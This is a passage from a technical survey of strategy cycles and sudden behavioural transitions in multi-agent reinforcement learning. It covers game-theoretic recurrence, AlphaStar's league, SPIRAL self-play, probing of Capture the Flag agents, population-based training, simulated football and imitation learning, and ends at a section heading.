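x = argmax { ⟨y, x⟩ − h(x) }.

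The term ⟨y, x⟩ is the total that the mixture x would have earned. The regulariser h (unrelated to the step size above) is a penalty that usually pulls the player towards trying all its actions.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, these dynamics are Poincaré recurrent if some equilibrium uses every action. This means that from almost every starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. The proof shows that in the space of payoff differences, a set of starting points keeps its volume as it moves, so it cannot shrink to a point. It also shows that a quantity built from the regularisers and the equilibrium stays constant along every path, which keeps the payoff differences bounded. The result holds even if the players use different regularisers, and it extends to networks of players who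 compete in pairs.

The players' average behaviour over time approaches equilibrium, which is why earlier work could report convergence. But their actual play keeps changing, and it can settle only if the game has a single equilibrium in which each player always chooses the same action.

These theorems assume continuous time. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) extends the recurrence result to a large class of games in which payoffs depend on the players' parameters in more complicated ways, as with neural networks. It also cites earlier findings that learning in discrete steps can gradually push play away from equilibrium, even in simple games.

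Such a smooth cycle can still produce abrupt changes in behaviour. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose both learn with the entropy regulariser, which makes the probability of heads 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), where a is the running difference between what heads and tails would have earned. If a swings between −10 and 10, the probability ranges from 0.005% to 99.995%. It rises from 10% to 90% as a moves from −2.2 to 2.2, which takes only about a tenth of the cycle. For most of the rest, the player almost always shows the same side while a moves steadily towards the next switch. The learner's internal totals can therefore change gradually while its behaviour hardly changes. A deep network keeps no such explicit totals, so the example shows only that this pattern is possible.

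### Transitive and cyclic games

In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019), a game is a function φ(v, w) that gives the result of agent v against agent w, with φ(w, v) = −φ(v, w). The game is transitive if every agent has a rating f such that

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

A symmetric zero-sum game is cyclic if every agent's results average zero over all opponents, so that wins against some opponents always come with losses against others. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. If an agent's rating is its average result, the transitive part is the difference between the two players' ratings, and the cyclic part is the remainder.

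Self-play relies on the transitive part. It assumes that an agent that beats its latest version has also improved against all the earlier ones.

Their "disc game" shows how badly this can fail. Each agent is a point in a disc, and φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. The game is purely cyclic, and three points at equal angles around the centre behave like Rock, Paper and Scissors. If an agent improves against its current self by gradient steps of size h, it follows the same outward spiral as in the xy game while it stays inside the disc, and each new version beats the one before. With h = 0.1, the agent turns by 5.7 degrees per step, so it beats each of its last 31 versions but loses to those from 32 to 63 steps back, which a test against the 30 most recent checkpoints would miss.

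### Telling a cycle from an advance

The remedy is to play all the checkpoints against one another, including those far apart in training, and to record the results in a payoff table. Three checkpoints are enough to show the principle. Suppose B beats A in two thirds of their games, and C beats B equally often. Whether this was progress depends on how C does against A:

| Pair | Pure advance | Half of each | Pure cycle |
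|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| C against B | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| C against A | 80% | 59% | 33% |
| Curl | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |

Balduzzi and colleagues define the curl as φ(C, B) + φ(B, A) − φ(C, A), where φ(C, B) is the base-2 logarithm of the odds that C beats B. The curl measures how far the three results depart from what ratings could explain. Odds of 2 to 1 give a φ of 1, so if C beats B and B beats A at those odds, ratings would predict a φ of 2 for C against A, or odds of 4 to 1. In the middle column, C still beats A, so looking only at who beats whom would not reveal a cycle, yet the cyclic part is as large as the transitive part.

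For larger tables, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, count cycles of three agents. They build a matrix A with a 1 wherever the row agent beats the column agent. The diagonal of A³ then gives the number of these cycles that pass through each agent. The method does not work for longer cycles, because higher powers of A also count routes that visit the same agent twice.

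Chance can also create cycles. If coin tosses decided every pairing, a quarter of all trios would form a cycle. Researchers therefore need many games per pair, or a rule that counts a win only above some margin.

A payoff cycle does not prove that an agent has gone back to an old strategy. If the latest checkpoint loses to a much earlier one, it may be playing in an entirely new way and have forgotten a defence. If an agent has gone back, its row in the table should match the earlier version's. In the rock-paper-scissors run, for example, versions 1 and 4 have the same results against every opponent. Even then, the two agents may win in different ways, so the researcher should also compare their moves.

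Balduzzi and colleagues add that an apparent advance may be part of a cycle that includes strategies the run has not yet produced. For example, if a run has produced Rock and Paper but not Scissors, Paper looks like the better strategy. A table of results between existing checkpoints cannot rule out such a cycle.

### Why real games look like spinning tops

Czarnecki and colleagues propose that games people enjoy combine the two parts in the shape of a spinning top. Height represents overall strength, and width represents how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles. The top is widest in the middle and narrows towards perfect play, where style matters less, and towards the bottom, where few strategies lose to everyone.

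Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the middle can be extremely wide. In their construction, players use their first moves only to signal which strategy they follow, then win or lose on purpose according to an agreed table. If each player can send n bits while both results are still possible, 2ⁿ strategies can produce any table of results, including one large cycle. Tic-tac-toe leaves room for 5.58 bits, enough for any table of 47 strategies. Go leaves room for at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. These strategies are not sensible ways to play, but their existence means that an agent could cycle for an entire training run without repeating a strategy.

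To look for the shape in practice, the researchers generated about 1,000 agents per game from search programs of varying strength, including some that tried to lose. They found it in tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, and small versions of Go and Hex, but not in Blotto, where players divide troops among battlefields and stronger strategies need an ever larger mixture.

They then simulated learning against a fixed number of past opponents. At each step, the weakest agent that beat the population on average replaced the oldest member. Small populations cycled in every real game. Above a critical size, learning reached the best strategies in almost all experiments. A purely transitive game required only one opponent, but no population size was large enough for the disc game.

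The picture implies that cycles should be most common among agents of middling strength and rarer as agents approach perfect play. The evidence for large video games is weaker. For StarCraft II, Czarnecki and colleagues used results from AlphaStar agents, and they note that the shape is partly due to how the agents were trained, because every later agent learned to beat the earliest ones, which puts those at the bottom. Still, a later paper, *A-PSRO* (2023), says that algorithms based on strategy gradients often stagnate in the cyclic part of real games.

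Balduzzi and colleagues compared ways of choosing training opponents in Blotto and in a related game with continuous choices. Their best method trains each useful agent only against opponents it already beats or draws with, which makes the population more varied. Training each agent to fix its weaknesses has the opposite effect in the disc game, because Rock becomes more like Scissors and the population shrinks towards the centre. Plain self-play did worst when they judged it by its final agent, but when they kept every agent it had produced, it slightly outperformed two of the more elaborate methods in Blotto. Old checkpoints can therefore still contain much of what self-play loses in a cycle.

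### Jumps that do not reverse

Agents can also jump between strategies because a training setting has crossed a critical value. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, analysed this with catastrophe theory, which describes how a smooth change in conditions can cause a sudden change in a system's state. They studied smooth Q-learning, a form of an algorithm that estimates the value of each action. An exploration rate δ controls how often agents try actions that seem worse. At equilibrium, an agent chooses action i with probability proportional to exp(rᵢ/δ), where rᵢ is the action's expected reward. When δ is large, all actions are about equally likely, and when it is close to zero, the agent nearly always takes the best one.

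Take two agents who each choose A or B. Both earn 3 if they both choose A, 2 if they both choose B, and nothing otherwise. If both choose A with probability p, the equilibrium condition is

δ ln(p/(1 − p)) = 5p − 2.

Suppose the agents have settled on B, with δ at 0.3 and p at 0.1%. Raising δ slowly to 0.7 lifts p only to 12%. At about 0.73, with p near 18%, the equilibrium around B disappears, and the agents move to one in which they choose A 98% of the time. If δ then returns to 0.3, they stay near A, because that equilibrium still exists at 0.3. The final state therefore depends on past as well as present levels of exploration.

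The jump improves the reward in this example, but Leonardos and Piliouras prove that, depending on the game, a period of exploration can multiply or divide the agents' eventual reward by an arbitrarily large factor.

Their results on convergence and jumps concern potential games, in which a single function tracks every player's incentive to change, as in this coordination game. They do not cover zero-sum games such as hide-and-seek. However, they suggest a useful experiment for runs in which a training setting changed shortly before a transition. Restoring the old setting would show whether the old behaviour returns. If it does not, the new setting may have triggered the transition without being needed to maintain the new behaviour. A later section discusses whether such jumps give any warning.

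### The AlphaStar league

StarCraft II is a hard test for methods meant to prevent strategy cycles. Players build an economy and an army while seeing only part of the map, and each type of army is strong against some others and weak against the rest. According to DeepMind, even fictitious self-play was not enough to produce strong agents. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe the league that replaced it.

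The league had twelve learning agents, which trained for 44 days and regularly added frozen copies of themselves as opponents. This produced almost 900 players. The agents had three different roles:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's three races, learned to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past players from the whole league. The remaining 15% went to past main agents they could no longer beat and to old exploiters, or to more self-play if there were none.
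- Three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents. After adding a copy to the league, they went back to their starting parameters.
- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat. They had a 25% chance of going back to their starting parameters whenever they added a copy.

Among past players, main agents played the hardest ones most often. By default, agent A faced opponent B with a probability proportional to (1 − P[A beats B])ᵖ, where a larger p favours hard opponents more strongly. For example, if p = 1 and A beats three opponents in 50%, 90% and 100% of games, A plays the first five times as often as the second and never plays the third. Under uniform sampling, a third of A's games would be against the opponent it always beats. A could also ignore a rare but effective counter-strategy, since losing to one player among hundreds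 barely lowers its average win rate.

Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of opponent choice in a smaller experiment on one map with one race. For forgetting, they used the agent's win rate against whichever past version it did worst against, averaged over training:

| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1143 | 69% |
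| Past versions, hardest most often | 1273 | 70% |
| Half latest, half hardest past versions | 1540 | 71% |

Plain self-play made agents strong but forgetful. On average, at least one past version beat the current one more often than not. Training only against past versions largely prevented forgetting but left the agents much weaker after the same amount of training. Mixing the two methods produced strong agents that forgot little. The 46% figure is good evidence of forgetting, but it does not show that the agents returned to earlier strategies.

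Adding exploiters helped further. Elo rose from 1540 with main agents alone to 1693 with main exploiters and 1824 with league exploiters as well. The performance of the league as a whole, measured with both sides choosing their best mixture of players, rose from 6% to 35% and then 62%.

In the analysis of the full league, one agent counted as beating another only if it won at least 70% of their games. By this measure, the payoff table contained about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter and about 200 that involved only main agents. The league's 900 players form about 121 million trios, so at most 2.5% of trios were cycles. Cycles with an exploiter were more numerous partly because more trios include one. But newer main agents also consistently beat older ones, as expected if the main agents were improving.

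As a further check, Vinyals and colleagues recalculated the Nash distribution, the mixture of players that is hardest to exploit, as the league grew. Nearly all the weight stayed on recent players, whereas old players should have regained weight if old strategies had become effective again. One player, for example, entered the mixture on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer agents had completely surpassed it.

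The league's success depended on human data as well as on the choice of opponents. All the agents began by imitating human games, and a penalty during training kept them from moving too far from human play. In the smaller experiment, agents trained without human data reached an Elo of only 149. The penalty probably also reduced forgetting, since it kept pulling the agents back to a varied set of strategies.

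It also matters which agents in the league a researcher follows, because the exploiters switched rapidly between types of army while the main agents changed more slowly. Some of the exploiters' changes followed a parameter reset, so they did not happen within one continuous course of learning.

### Self-play in language models

Language models can also learn by self-play. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, a three-card game called Kuhn Poker, and a simple negotiation game. The same model played both sides for 400 training steps, writing out its reasoning before each move.

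Liu and colleagues compared the model with its own version from 16 steps earlier. It won 52.3% of games at step 16, 51.7% at step 128 and 50.9% at step 384. They take this as a sign that the opponent kept pace with the model. The win rates would look much the same if the model were cycling through strategies, because it played only against a recent version of itself in this comparison.

Other results make a pure cycle unlikely. One model's average win rate against a fixed opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash, rose from 18.7% to 59.5% over six games, three of which it had not trained on. Its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. The model could still have cycled in one of the games while improving overall. Kuhn Poker is the most likely candidate, since good play there requires bluffing with the right frequency. Czarnecki and colleagues also found that the strategies in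 Kuhn Poker resemble those of Blotto more than a spinning top. A payoff table of checkpoints for that game alone would show whether the model cycled there.

*SPIRAL* reports one sudden shift, which it calls "thinking collapse". With a simpler learning rule, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and it began to give moves without explanation. Its reasoning score fell from 44% to 40%. The paper describes the collapse in one place as happening within 100 policy iterations and in another as starting after 200 steps, so it is unclear how quickly it happened.

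They prevented the collapse by giving each role in each game its own baseline b, a running average of the reward R. The model then learned from

A = R − b,

the amount by which a result beat the usual one for that role. The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, for example, and without separate baselines the model gets credit for wins that it owes to moving first. With them, its reasoning stayed at about 1,300 to 1,500 characters. The shift therefore had its origin in a noisy training signal and not in an opponent's new strategy. A payoff table could show that the collapsed model played worse, but finding the cause took a change to the learning rule.

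### Does an old strategy bring back an old representation?

In the disc game, an agent's parameters are its strategy, so an agent that plays as it did before has returned to the same direction in the disc. But a deep network can produce the same behaviour with many sets of parameters, so it might return to Rock by restoring its old representation or by building a new one that leads to the same moves.

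The methods in this section cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Balduzzi and colleagues deliberately define an agent by what it can do, so two networks with identical results count as the same agent. Vinyals and colleagues tracked their league by match results and the units agents built, neither of which depends on how the network represents the game.

Testing directly whether an old representation returns with its strategy would require a network that cycles several times in one run, which plain self-play in a small cyclic game should produce. Researchers could show the same fixed situations to two checkpoints that play Rock and to the Paper and Scissors checkpoints between them. They would measure which situations produce similar activations in each checkpoint, then compare those patterns across checkpoints. Unlike a probe fitted at one checkpoint, this comparison still works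 if the network's internal directions have drifted. If the two Rock checkpoints resemble each other more than either resembles the Paper checkpoint between them, the old representation has at least partly returned.

The time needed to relearn Rock would provide further evidence. If the second switch to Rock takes far fewer updates than the first, under the same conditions and against the same opponents, the network probably kept part of its Rock strategy while playing something else.

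## Capture the Flag: knowledge decoded from the network as tactics came and went

Before the StarCraft II league, DeepMind researchers trained agents to play the video-game mode Capture the Flag. At several points in training, they tested which facts about the game they could decode from the agents' networks. This let them compare the results with the agents' tactics at each point.

### The game and the agents

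Each team has a base with a flag. A player picks up the other team's flag by touching it, and scores by carrying it home while their own flag is there. Tagging an opponent sends them back to their own base. A tagged player who was carrying a flag drops it, and the flag is "stray" until somebody touches it. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents to play a version of this game in Quake III Arena, in teams of two on randomly generated maps. The work appeared in *Science* in 2019. The agents saw low-resolution images from their character's point of view, 15 times a second. Thirty agents trained together for about 450,000 games each, with teammates and opponents drawn from the same population and usually of similar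 strength.

Agents that learned only from wins and losses made no progress, because one result gives little information about which of 4,500 actions mattered. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent a learned internal reward. The game registers 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, and each agent had its own weight for each kind. Reinforcement learning trained the policy to collect as much weighted reward as possible, while a slower process adjusted the weights so that the agent won more games. As a result, both the agents' rewards and their opponents changed during training.

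The network contained two LSTMs that ran at different speeds. The slow one updated its memory state every 5 to 20 steps and predicted a probability distribution P for an internal variable z. The fast one updated at every step and revised this to a distribution Q in the light of the newest image. The agent then acted on a value of z drawn from Q. In simplified form, training maximised

E[R] − KL(Q ‖ P),

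where R is the total internal reward to come. The second term penalises the fast LSTM for departing from the slow one's prediction, which encourages plans that last longer than a single step. The agents also had a separate memory in which they could store and look up earlier experience.

### Two hundred facts about the game

Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes/no questions about the state of the game, such as whether the agent had the flag or had recently seen its teammate. They asked each question about five moments, from 20 frames earlier to 20 frames later, which makes 200 facts. The game engine supplied the correct answers. For each fact, they fitted a linear probe, in this case a logistic regression, to predict the answer from the memory states of the two LSTMs. They used 4.5 million game situations and tested each probe on games they had not used to fit it. The 200 facts overlap considerably,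 since a flag that is stray now was probably stray a moment ago.

They scored the probes by the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that, given one random situation where the answer is yes and one where it is no, the probe rates the first as more likely to be a yes. Guessing gives 50%, even when one answer is much rarer than the other.

The probe for whether both flags were stray scored 91% on the trained agent and 70% on an agent trained by self-play. The self-play agent also had fixed rewards and a single LSTM, so the gap may come from any of these differences. Both agents were fully trained, so the comparison does not show when the knowledge appeared.

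In the probes on earlier checkpoints, facts about the agent's own base became readable first, followed by facts about the opponents' base and picking up the flag. Facts about tagging and the teammate's situation came later. The agents learned all of this from playing, as nobody trained them to answer the questions.

Some of the knowledge may simply have been read from the screen, which displays the status of the flags. Jaderberg and colleagues included an untrained network as a baseline. They also measured which pixels most affected a neuron that responded when an opponent held the flag. In one situation, the neuron was at first most sensitive to the opponent carrying the flag. After that opponent had been tagged and the flag returned, it was most sensitive to the on-screen display. So the network had linked two different sources of information about whether an opponent held the flag.

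### A neuron for the teammate's flag

After about 45,000 games, a probe could decode from the network whether the agent's teammate was holding the flag, but the information was spread over many neurons. At around 200,000 games, a single neuron carried it.

To find such neurons, Jaderberg and colleagues recorded 100 games against Bot 3, a scripted opponent of medium strength. For each fact, they looked for the neuron and cut-off value that best separated the steps where the fact was true from those where it was false. They called the neuron highly selective if this comparison was right in more than 97% of the steps. The trained agent had four such neurons and the self-play agent had two.

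The two dates are 155,000 games apart, about a third of training, so they do not show that the change was sudden. The 97% rule is also pass/fail, so the neuron may have become more selective gradually and only crossed the threshold late. And if the teammate held the flag in fewer than 3% of steps, a rule that always gave "no" would also pass. The teammate probably held it much more often in these games, because strong agents capture many flags against a medium bot, but a score that corrects for how often this happens would date the change more reliably.

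Jaderberg and colleagues read the activity of the teammate neuron but report no test in which they switched it off, so its effect on play is unknown. Work on image recognition gives a reason not to assume that the neuron made the agents play better or differently. DeepMind (2018) reports that in networks that classify pictures, neurons that responded to only one category, such as cats, were easier to interpret but no more important than the others.

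### Finding tactics without labels

To track behaviour, Jaderberg and colleagues cut recorded games into two-second clips of 30 steps. They described each step with 56 yes/no features, such as which room the agent was in, who was visible and where the flags were. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it, reduced each clip to 128 numbers. They then fitted a mixture of 32 bell-shaped clusters to 400,000 of these compressed clips and assigned each clip to a cluster. They gave clusters names such as "home base defence" only afterwards.

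How often an agent's clips fall into each cluster gives a profile of its behaviour. If two agents spend shares pₖ and qₖ of their time in cluster k, the Hellinger distance H between their profiles is given by

H² = 1 − Σ √(pₖqₖ).

It is 0 if the profiles are identical and 1 if the agents share no behaviour at all.

The method suits the study of transitions because all the agents share one set of clusters, so a change in the profile cannot come from redefining the tactics. The opponents also stayed the same at every checkpoint, since each agent played alongside a copy of itself against a pair of Bot 3s. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, a change in the hiders' behaviour during training may be a reaction to the seekers. But the agents may defend less against a medium bot than against one another, the researchers chose the number of clusters themselves, and a two-second clip cannot capture a long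 plan.

Three of the 32 behaviours changed in clearly different ways during training. Agents began "camping", or waiting in the opponents' base for its flag to reappear, early on. Following a teammate who was carrying the flag became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. Agents defended their home base more often towards the end.

Jaderberg and colleagues write that home base defence "resurges", which implies that it had been more common earlier. That alone could suggest a strategy cycle. However, the agents' ratings kept rising in tournaments that included earlier checkpoints, scripted bots and people, so they were not simply cycling through the same strategies. Early agents might also have stayed near their own base because they could do little else, and two-second clips of that could look much like deliberate defence.

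### Knowledge, tactics and ratings on one time line

*Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), a later account for general readers, gives approximate dates for when the agents overtook human players. Synced (2019), a technology news site, puts average human players at an Elo rating of 1050, strong ones at 1300 and the final agents at 1600. An agent that acts randomly has a rating of about 500.

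| Games played | Inside the network | Tactics and internal reward | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Own base readable, then opponents' base and flag pick-up | Camping appears; large reward for picking up the flag | Rising from about 500 |
| 45,000 | Teammate's flag readable from many neurons | – | – |
| 100,000 | – | – | 1050 |
| 180,000 | – | – | 1300 |
| 200,000 | One neuron for the teammate's flag | Profile closest to that of human players | Above 1300 |
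| Midway | – | Following a teammate very common, then mostly dropped | – |
| Late | Memory look-ups centre on the entrances to both bases | More home base defence; tagging and opponents' captures count twice as much | Nearly 1600 |

The Elo rating rose steadily, by about 5.5 points per thousand games up to the level of average humans, 3.1 from there to the level of strong humans, and 1.1 after that. At this resolution, overall strength doesn't jump when a tactic comes or goes, so Elo, like the hiders' reward in hide-and-seek, is a poor way to detect changes in strategy.

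The descriptions give the order of the tactics but are too coarse to establish whether a change took 2% of training or 20%. Capture the Flag is therefore good evidence that agents replaced some tactics with others, but weaker evidence that they did so abruptly.

Following a teammate is the clearest case of knowledge coming before behaviour. An agent can follow a flag carrier reliably only if it can tell that its teammate has the flag. This information could be decoded from the network after a tenth of training, well before the tactic was most common, around the middle. The dedicated neuron appeared roughly when following was common, but the fully trained agents still had it after mostly giving up the tactic, so the neuron was not enough to sustain it. The neuron may not have been needed to start the tactic either, since the information was available much earlier in another form.

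The agents also had facts about their own base from very early on, yet home base defence became prominent only late in training. By then, the internal reward's initially large weight on picking up the opponents' flag had fallen, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponents' capture had both doubled. Jaderberg and colleagues connect the rise in defence with the heavier penalty. Their fixed-reward agents used the standard Quake points, in which an opponents' capture carries no penalty. The late change in tactics may therefore have needed a new incentive more than new knowledge. To test this, researchers could continue training from a midway checkpoint with the reward weights frozen. If defence still became just as common, the change in reward was not its cause.

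Camping and the knowledge it depends on both appeared early, so it remains unclear which came first. Agents without the slow LSTM never camped, so the network's design also mattered.

In *Capture the Flag*, Jaderberg and colleagues suggest that following declined because the agents had learned to divide the work better. A separate test gives this some support. In a version of the game without opponents, pairs of fully trained agents captured 37 flags per match on average, compared with 23 for pairs without the slow LSTM and 9 for the self-play agents. But these results are for the end of training. Researchers could run the same test on pairs of earlier checkpoints to see whether cooperation improved as following declined.

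The networks also kept changing after the basic facts could be decoded from them. The places agents recalled from their separate memory shifted considerably throughout training, until they were mainly the entrances to the two bases. This probably helped the agents find their way on unfamiliar maps. Decoding a list of yes/no facts would not reveal this kind of change, because it concerns which information the agent retrieves.

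### How copying agents can cause jumps

The slower process that adjusted the internal rewards was population-based training. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a way to tune hyperparameters, which are a learning algorithm's settings, such as its step size. Many networks train in parallel, each with its own settings. At intervals, the method replaces a network that performs badly with a copy of a better one, and the copy continues training with slightly altered settings.

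In Capture the Flag, the training system periodically compared each agent with another from the population. It used their Elo ratings, rᵢ and rⱼ, to estimate how often a team of two copies of the first would beat two copies of the second:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−2(rᵢ − rⱼ)/400)).

If one agent was clearly worse than another, it copied the other's network, reward weights and hyperparameters. Most of the copied reward weights and hyperparameters had a 5% chance of being raised or lowered by 20%. The next such change could come only after another 1,000 games.

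Jaderberg and colleagues give a threshold of 70% for copying. If this means that the better agent must have at least a 70% chance of winning, the formula requires a gap of at least 74 points between the two ratings. An agent that copies another therefore instantly gains at least 74 points, about 7% of the rise from 500 to 1600. Its tactics and internal representations change at the same moment, so a graph of "agent 12" would show a simultaneous transition in both, although no network had learned anything at that point.

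Copying can also change the population's average quickly. Suppose one of the 30 agents discovers a tactic that makes it strong enough to be copied. Every 1,000 games, each agent without the tactic is compared with a random other agent, and copies it if it has the tactic. The expected number of agents with the tactic then grows from 1 to 2, 4, 7, 13, 21, 27 and finally almost 30. The tactic spreads through the population in about 7,000 games, or 1.6% of training, even if the first agent needed 100,000 games to learn it. Meanwhile, the other agents also face new opponents, which may make further strategy changes worthwhile.

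This calculation assumes the fastest plausible spread, but tactics do spread this way. Jaderberg and colleagues' earlier paper on population-based training describes how the method passes on the discoveries of agents that were lucky in exploring their environment. The same process can eliminate a tactic. Following a teammate might have become less common because networks unlearned it, or because agents that relied on it were overwritten by agents that did not.

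The reward weights can also jump, because an agent can copy a very different set of weights all at once from an agent that has been accumulating changes for a long time. Without copying, each change alters a weight by at most 20%, so doubling it takes at least four increases (1.2⁴ is about 2.07).

Researchers can separate learning from copying by tracing a final agent's ancestry backwards, switching to the parent's record wherever a copy was made. Copying leaves the parent's network unchanged, so any sharp change in the network along this line must come from learning. Jaderberg and colleagues published a family tree of this kind for the Capture the Flag population, and running the probes and the behaviour clusters along one branch would give a cleaner timeline. The surviving branch is not typical, however, because it consists of the networks that improved fast enough to be copied. The 30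 agents also do not count as 30 repetitions of the experiment, since they trained against one another and exchanged networks.

Population-based training may also affect how long an internal change can precede a change in behaviour. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) shows that the method favours short-term gains. When it controlled the learning rate of an image classifier, it reduced the rate too early because this improved accuracy immediately. Final accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 76.6% for a schedule tuned by hand. In a population of game-playing agents, a network that is slowly building a useful representation gains no advantage in selection from it until it wins more games. If a rival that improves faster overtakes it first, the representation is lost before it can affect play.

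## Football and imitation: when agents begin to represent one another

In Capture the Flag, a probe could read from an agent's network whether a teammate had the flag, long before agents started commonly following that teammate. An agent needs some information about a partner to coordinate with it, so a shift from individual to coordinated play might begin with new information inside the network. But the network may also have held that information long before anything in training made it worth using.

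Two experiments tracked agents as their strategies changed. In one, football players stopped crowding around the ball and began to pass. In the other, agents learned to follow an expert, then to remember its route, and finally to do without the expert.

### Football players who stop crowding the ball

In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) trained teams of two simulated humanoids with 56 joints each. The players received the positions and velocities of the ball, the goals and the other players as numbers, so the network had information about the teammate from the start.

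Liu and colleagues trained their agents in three stages. First, a network learned to move like a human from about 105 minutes of motion-capture recordings of footballers. All later agents used this network, unchanged, to control their bodies. Separate agents then practised four drills: following a moving target, dribbling, shooting, and kicking the ball to a target. Finally, a population of 16 agents learned to play two against two, with a penalty for straying too far from the drill behaviour. This last stage was the only one that involved other players, and it took 80 billion steps, or six weeks. Liu and colleagues ran it three times with separate populations.

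The agents earned reward for goals, for running towards the ball and for moving the ball towards the opponents' goal. None of these rewards directly encouraged teamwork. To track teamwork, the researchers measured the division of labour, the share of time in which exactly one of a team's two players is within two metres of the ball. This share fell at first because both players rushed at the ball as they learned to run, get up after a fall and win the ball. After 1.5 billion steps, or about 24 hours, the share began to rise, and it ended above 0.85. The players also passed more. At the end of training, 6% of touches were passes of at least five metres, and about 40% of those travelled more than ten.

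Liu and colleagues call the reversal a transition, and play did change qualitatively. The rise began 2% of the way through training, but that figure doesn't show how long it took. The cause is also uncertain. Population-based training adjusted the reward weights, as it did in Capture the Flag, so a lower weight on running towards the ball could have reduced crowding around it without any new understanding of the teammate.

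To find out what the policy responded to, the researchers moved one object at a time. They took a game state s, made a copy s′ in which one object b was at a random place on the pitch, and measured how much the policy changed:

D(b) = E[KL(π(· | s′) ‖ π(· | s))].

A large D for the teammate means the player would have acted very differently had the teammate stood elsewhere. The researchers also set up a five-second test game in which kicking towards a teammate on the wing should help. They recorded where the ball went and whether the agents' value functions, which predict future reward, gave higher values when the ball travelled towards the teammate.

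| Measure | Early in training | After 80 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Division of labour | Falls for about 24 hours | Above 0.85 |
| Influence of the ball compared with the teammate | 40 times as large (at 5 hours) | Less than 5 times |
| Influence of the ball compared with either opponent | 700 times as large (at 5 hours) | About 10 times |
| Kicks towards the teammate's side in the test game | Drop below 50% | 60% |
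| Correlation between predicted reward and the ball moving towards the teammate | Negative for about 10 hours | 0.2 to 0.4 |

The teammate's influence on the policy, measured relative to the ball's, grew at least eightfold, and an opponent's grew about seventyfold. These increases show that the policy acts on information about other players, which a probe's accuracy does not show. But the measure compares only inputs with outputs, so it does not reveal how the network represents the teammate internally.

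The value function may have changed before the players' behaviour did. Its preference for balls played towards the teammate turned positive after about ten hours, some 14 hours (about 1.4% of training) before the division of labour began to recover. The lead is uncertain because both times are approximate and they mark different kinds of change, a zero crossing and a turning point. A lead would not be surprising, since the learning algorithm uses the value function to improve the policy.

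Liu and colleagues also probed the LSTM's memory state, mainly in their best agent. A linear probe predicted which of the two teammates was closer to the ball more accurately from the memory state than from the raw observations of five consecutive steps. A player needs this information to decide whether to go for the ball or leave it. However, the probe predicted whether the teammate had fallen over more accurately from the raw observations.

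These probes do not show when that happened. The researchers compared five agents from one population, with Elo ratings from 800 to 1250, and found that a probe could predict coming events better from the stronger agents' memory. This links the information in an agent's memory to its skill, but not to the reversal at 1.5 billion steps.

### Following an expert, remembering its route and acting alone

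The imitation experiment has clearer stages. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) and its earlier version, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), describe agents that must visit coloured spheres in a cyclic order that is fixed within each game but changes between games. The agent is not told the order. It gains 1 point for a correct sphere and loses 1 for a wrong one. The reverse order also counts as correct, so with four spheres, two of the six possible cycles are correct. During training, a scripted expert walks the correct route but vanishes and reappears at random.

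The researchers measured how much an agent gains from the expert with

CT = ½(A_full − A_solo)/E + ½(A_half − A_solo)/E.

E is the expert's score, and the other terms are the agent's scores when the expert is present throughout (full), absent throughout (solo), or present only for the first half (half). Suppose the expert scores 20. An agent that can only follow the expert scores 20, 0 and 10 in those three conditions, so its CT is 0.75. An agent that also remembers the route scores 20, 0 and 20, so its CT is 1. An agent that needs no expert scores 20 every time, so its CT is 0.

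In a small, empty world, training went through four stages. The agent first learned to move around, with little gain in score. Then it learned to follow the expert, and CT rose to 0.75. CT approached 1 as the agent began to remember the route after the expert had vanished. Finally, CT fell back towards 0 while the score kept rising. The agent was now trying different orders of visiting the spheres and working out the correct one itself. It also completed the route more efficiently than the expert, which was scripted to pass through the centre of every sphere even though touching the edge is enough.

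CT would also fall if the agent lost its ability to learn from the expert, so identifying the last transition requires both CT and the score. The order of the stages is well supported, but their boundaries come from the curves of representative runs, and neither version gives the width of the transitions.

Each later stage depended on what training rewarded. If the expert never vanished, agents needed less experience to learn to follow it but did not learn to remember. If the expert never appeared, they did not learn to experiment either, and avoided the spheres. In another run, the training system enlarged the world whenever CT exceeded 0.8. The agent kept relying on the expert, with CT above 0.7, and never reached the fourth stage.

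### A representation that training put there

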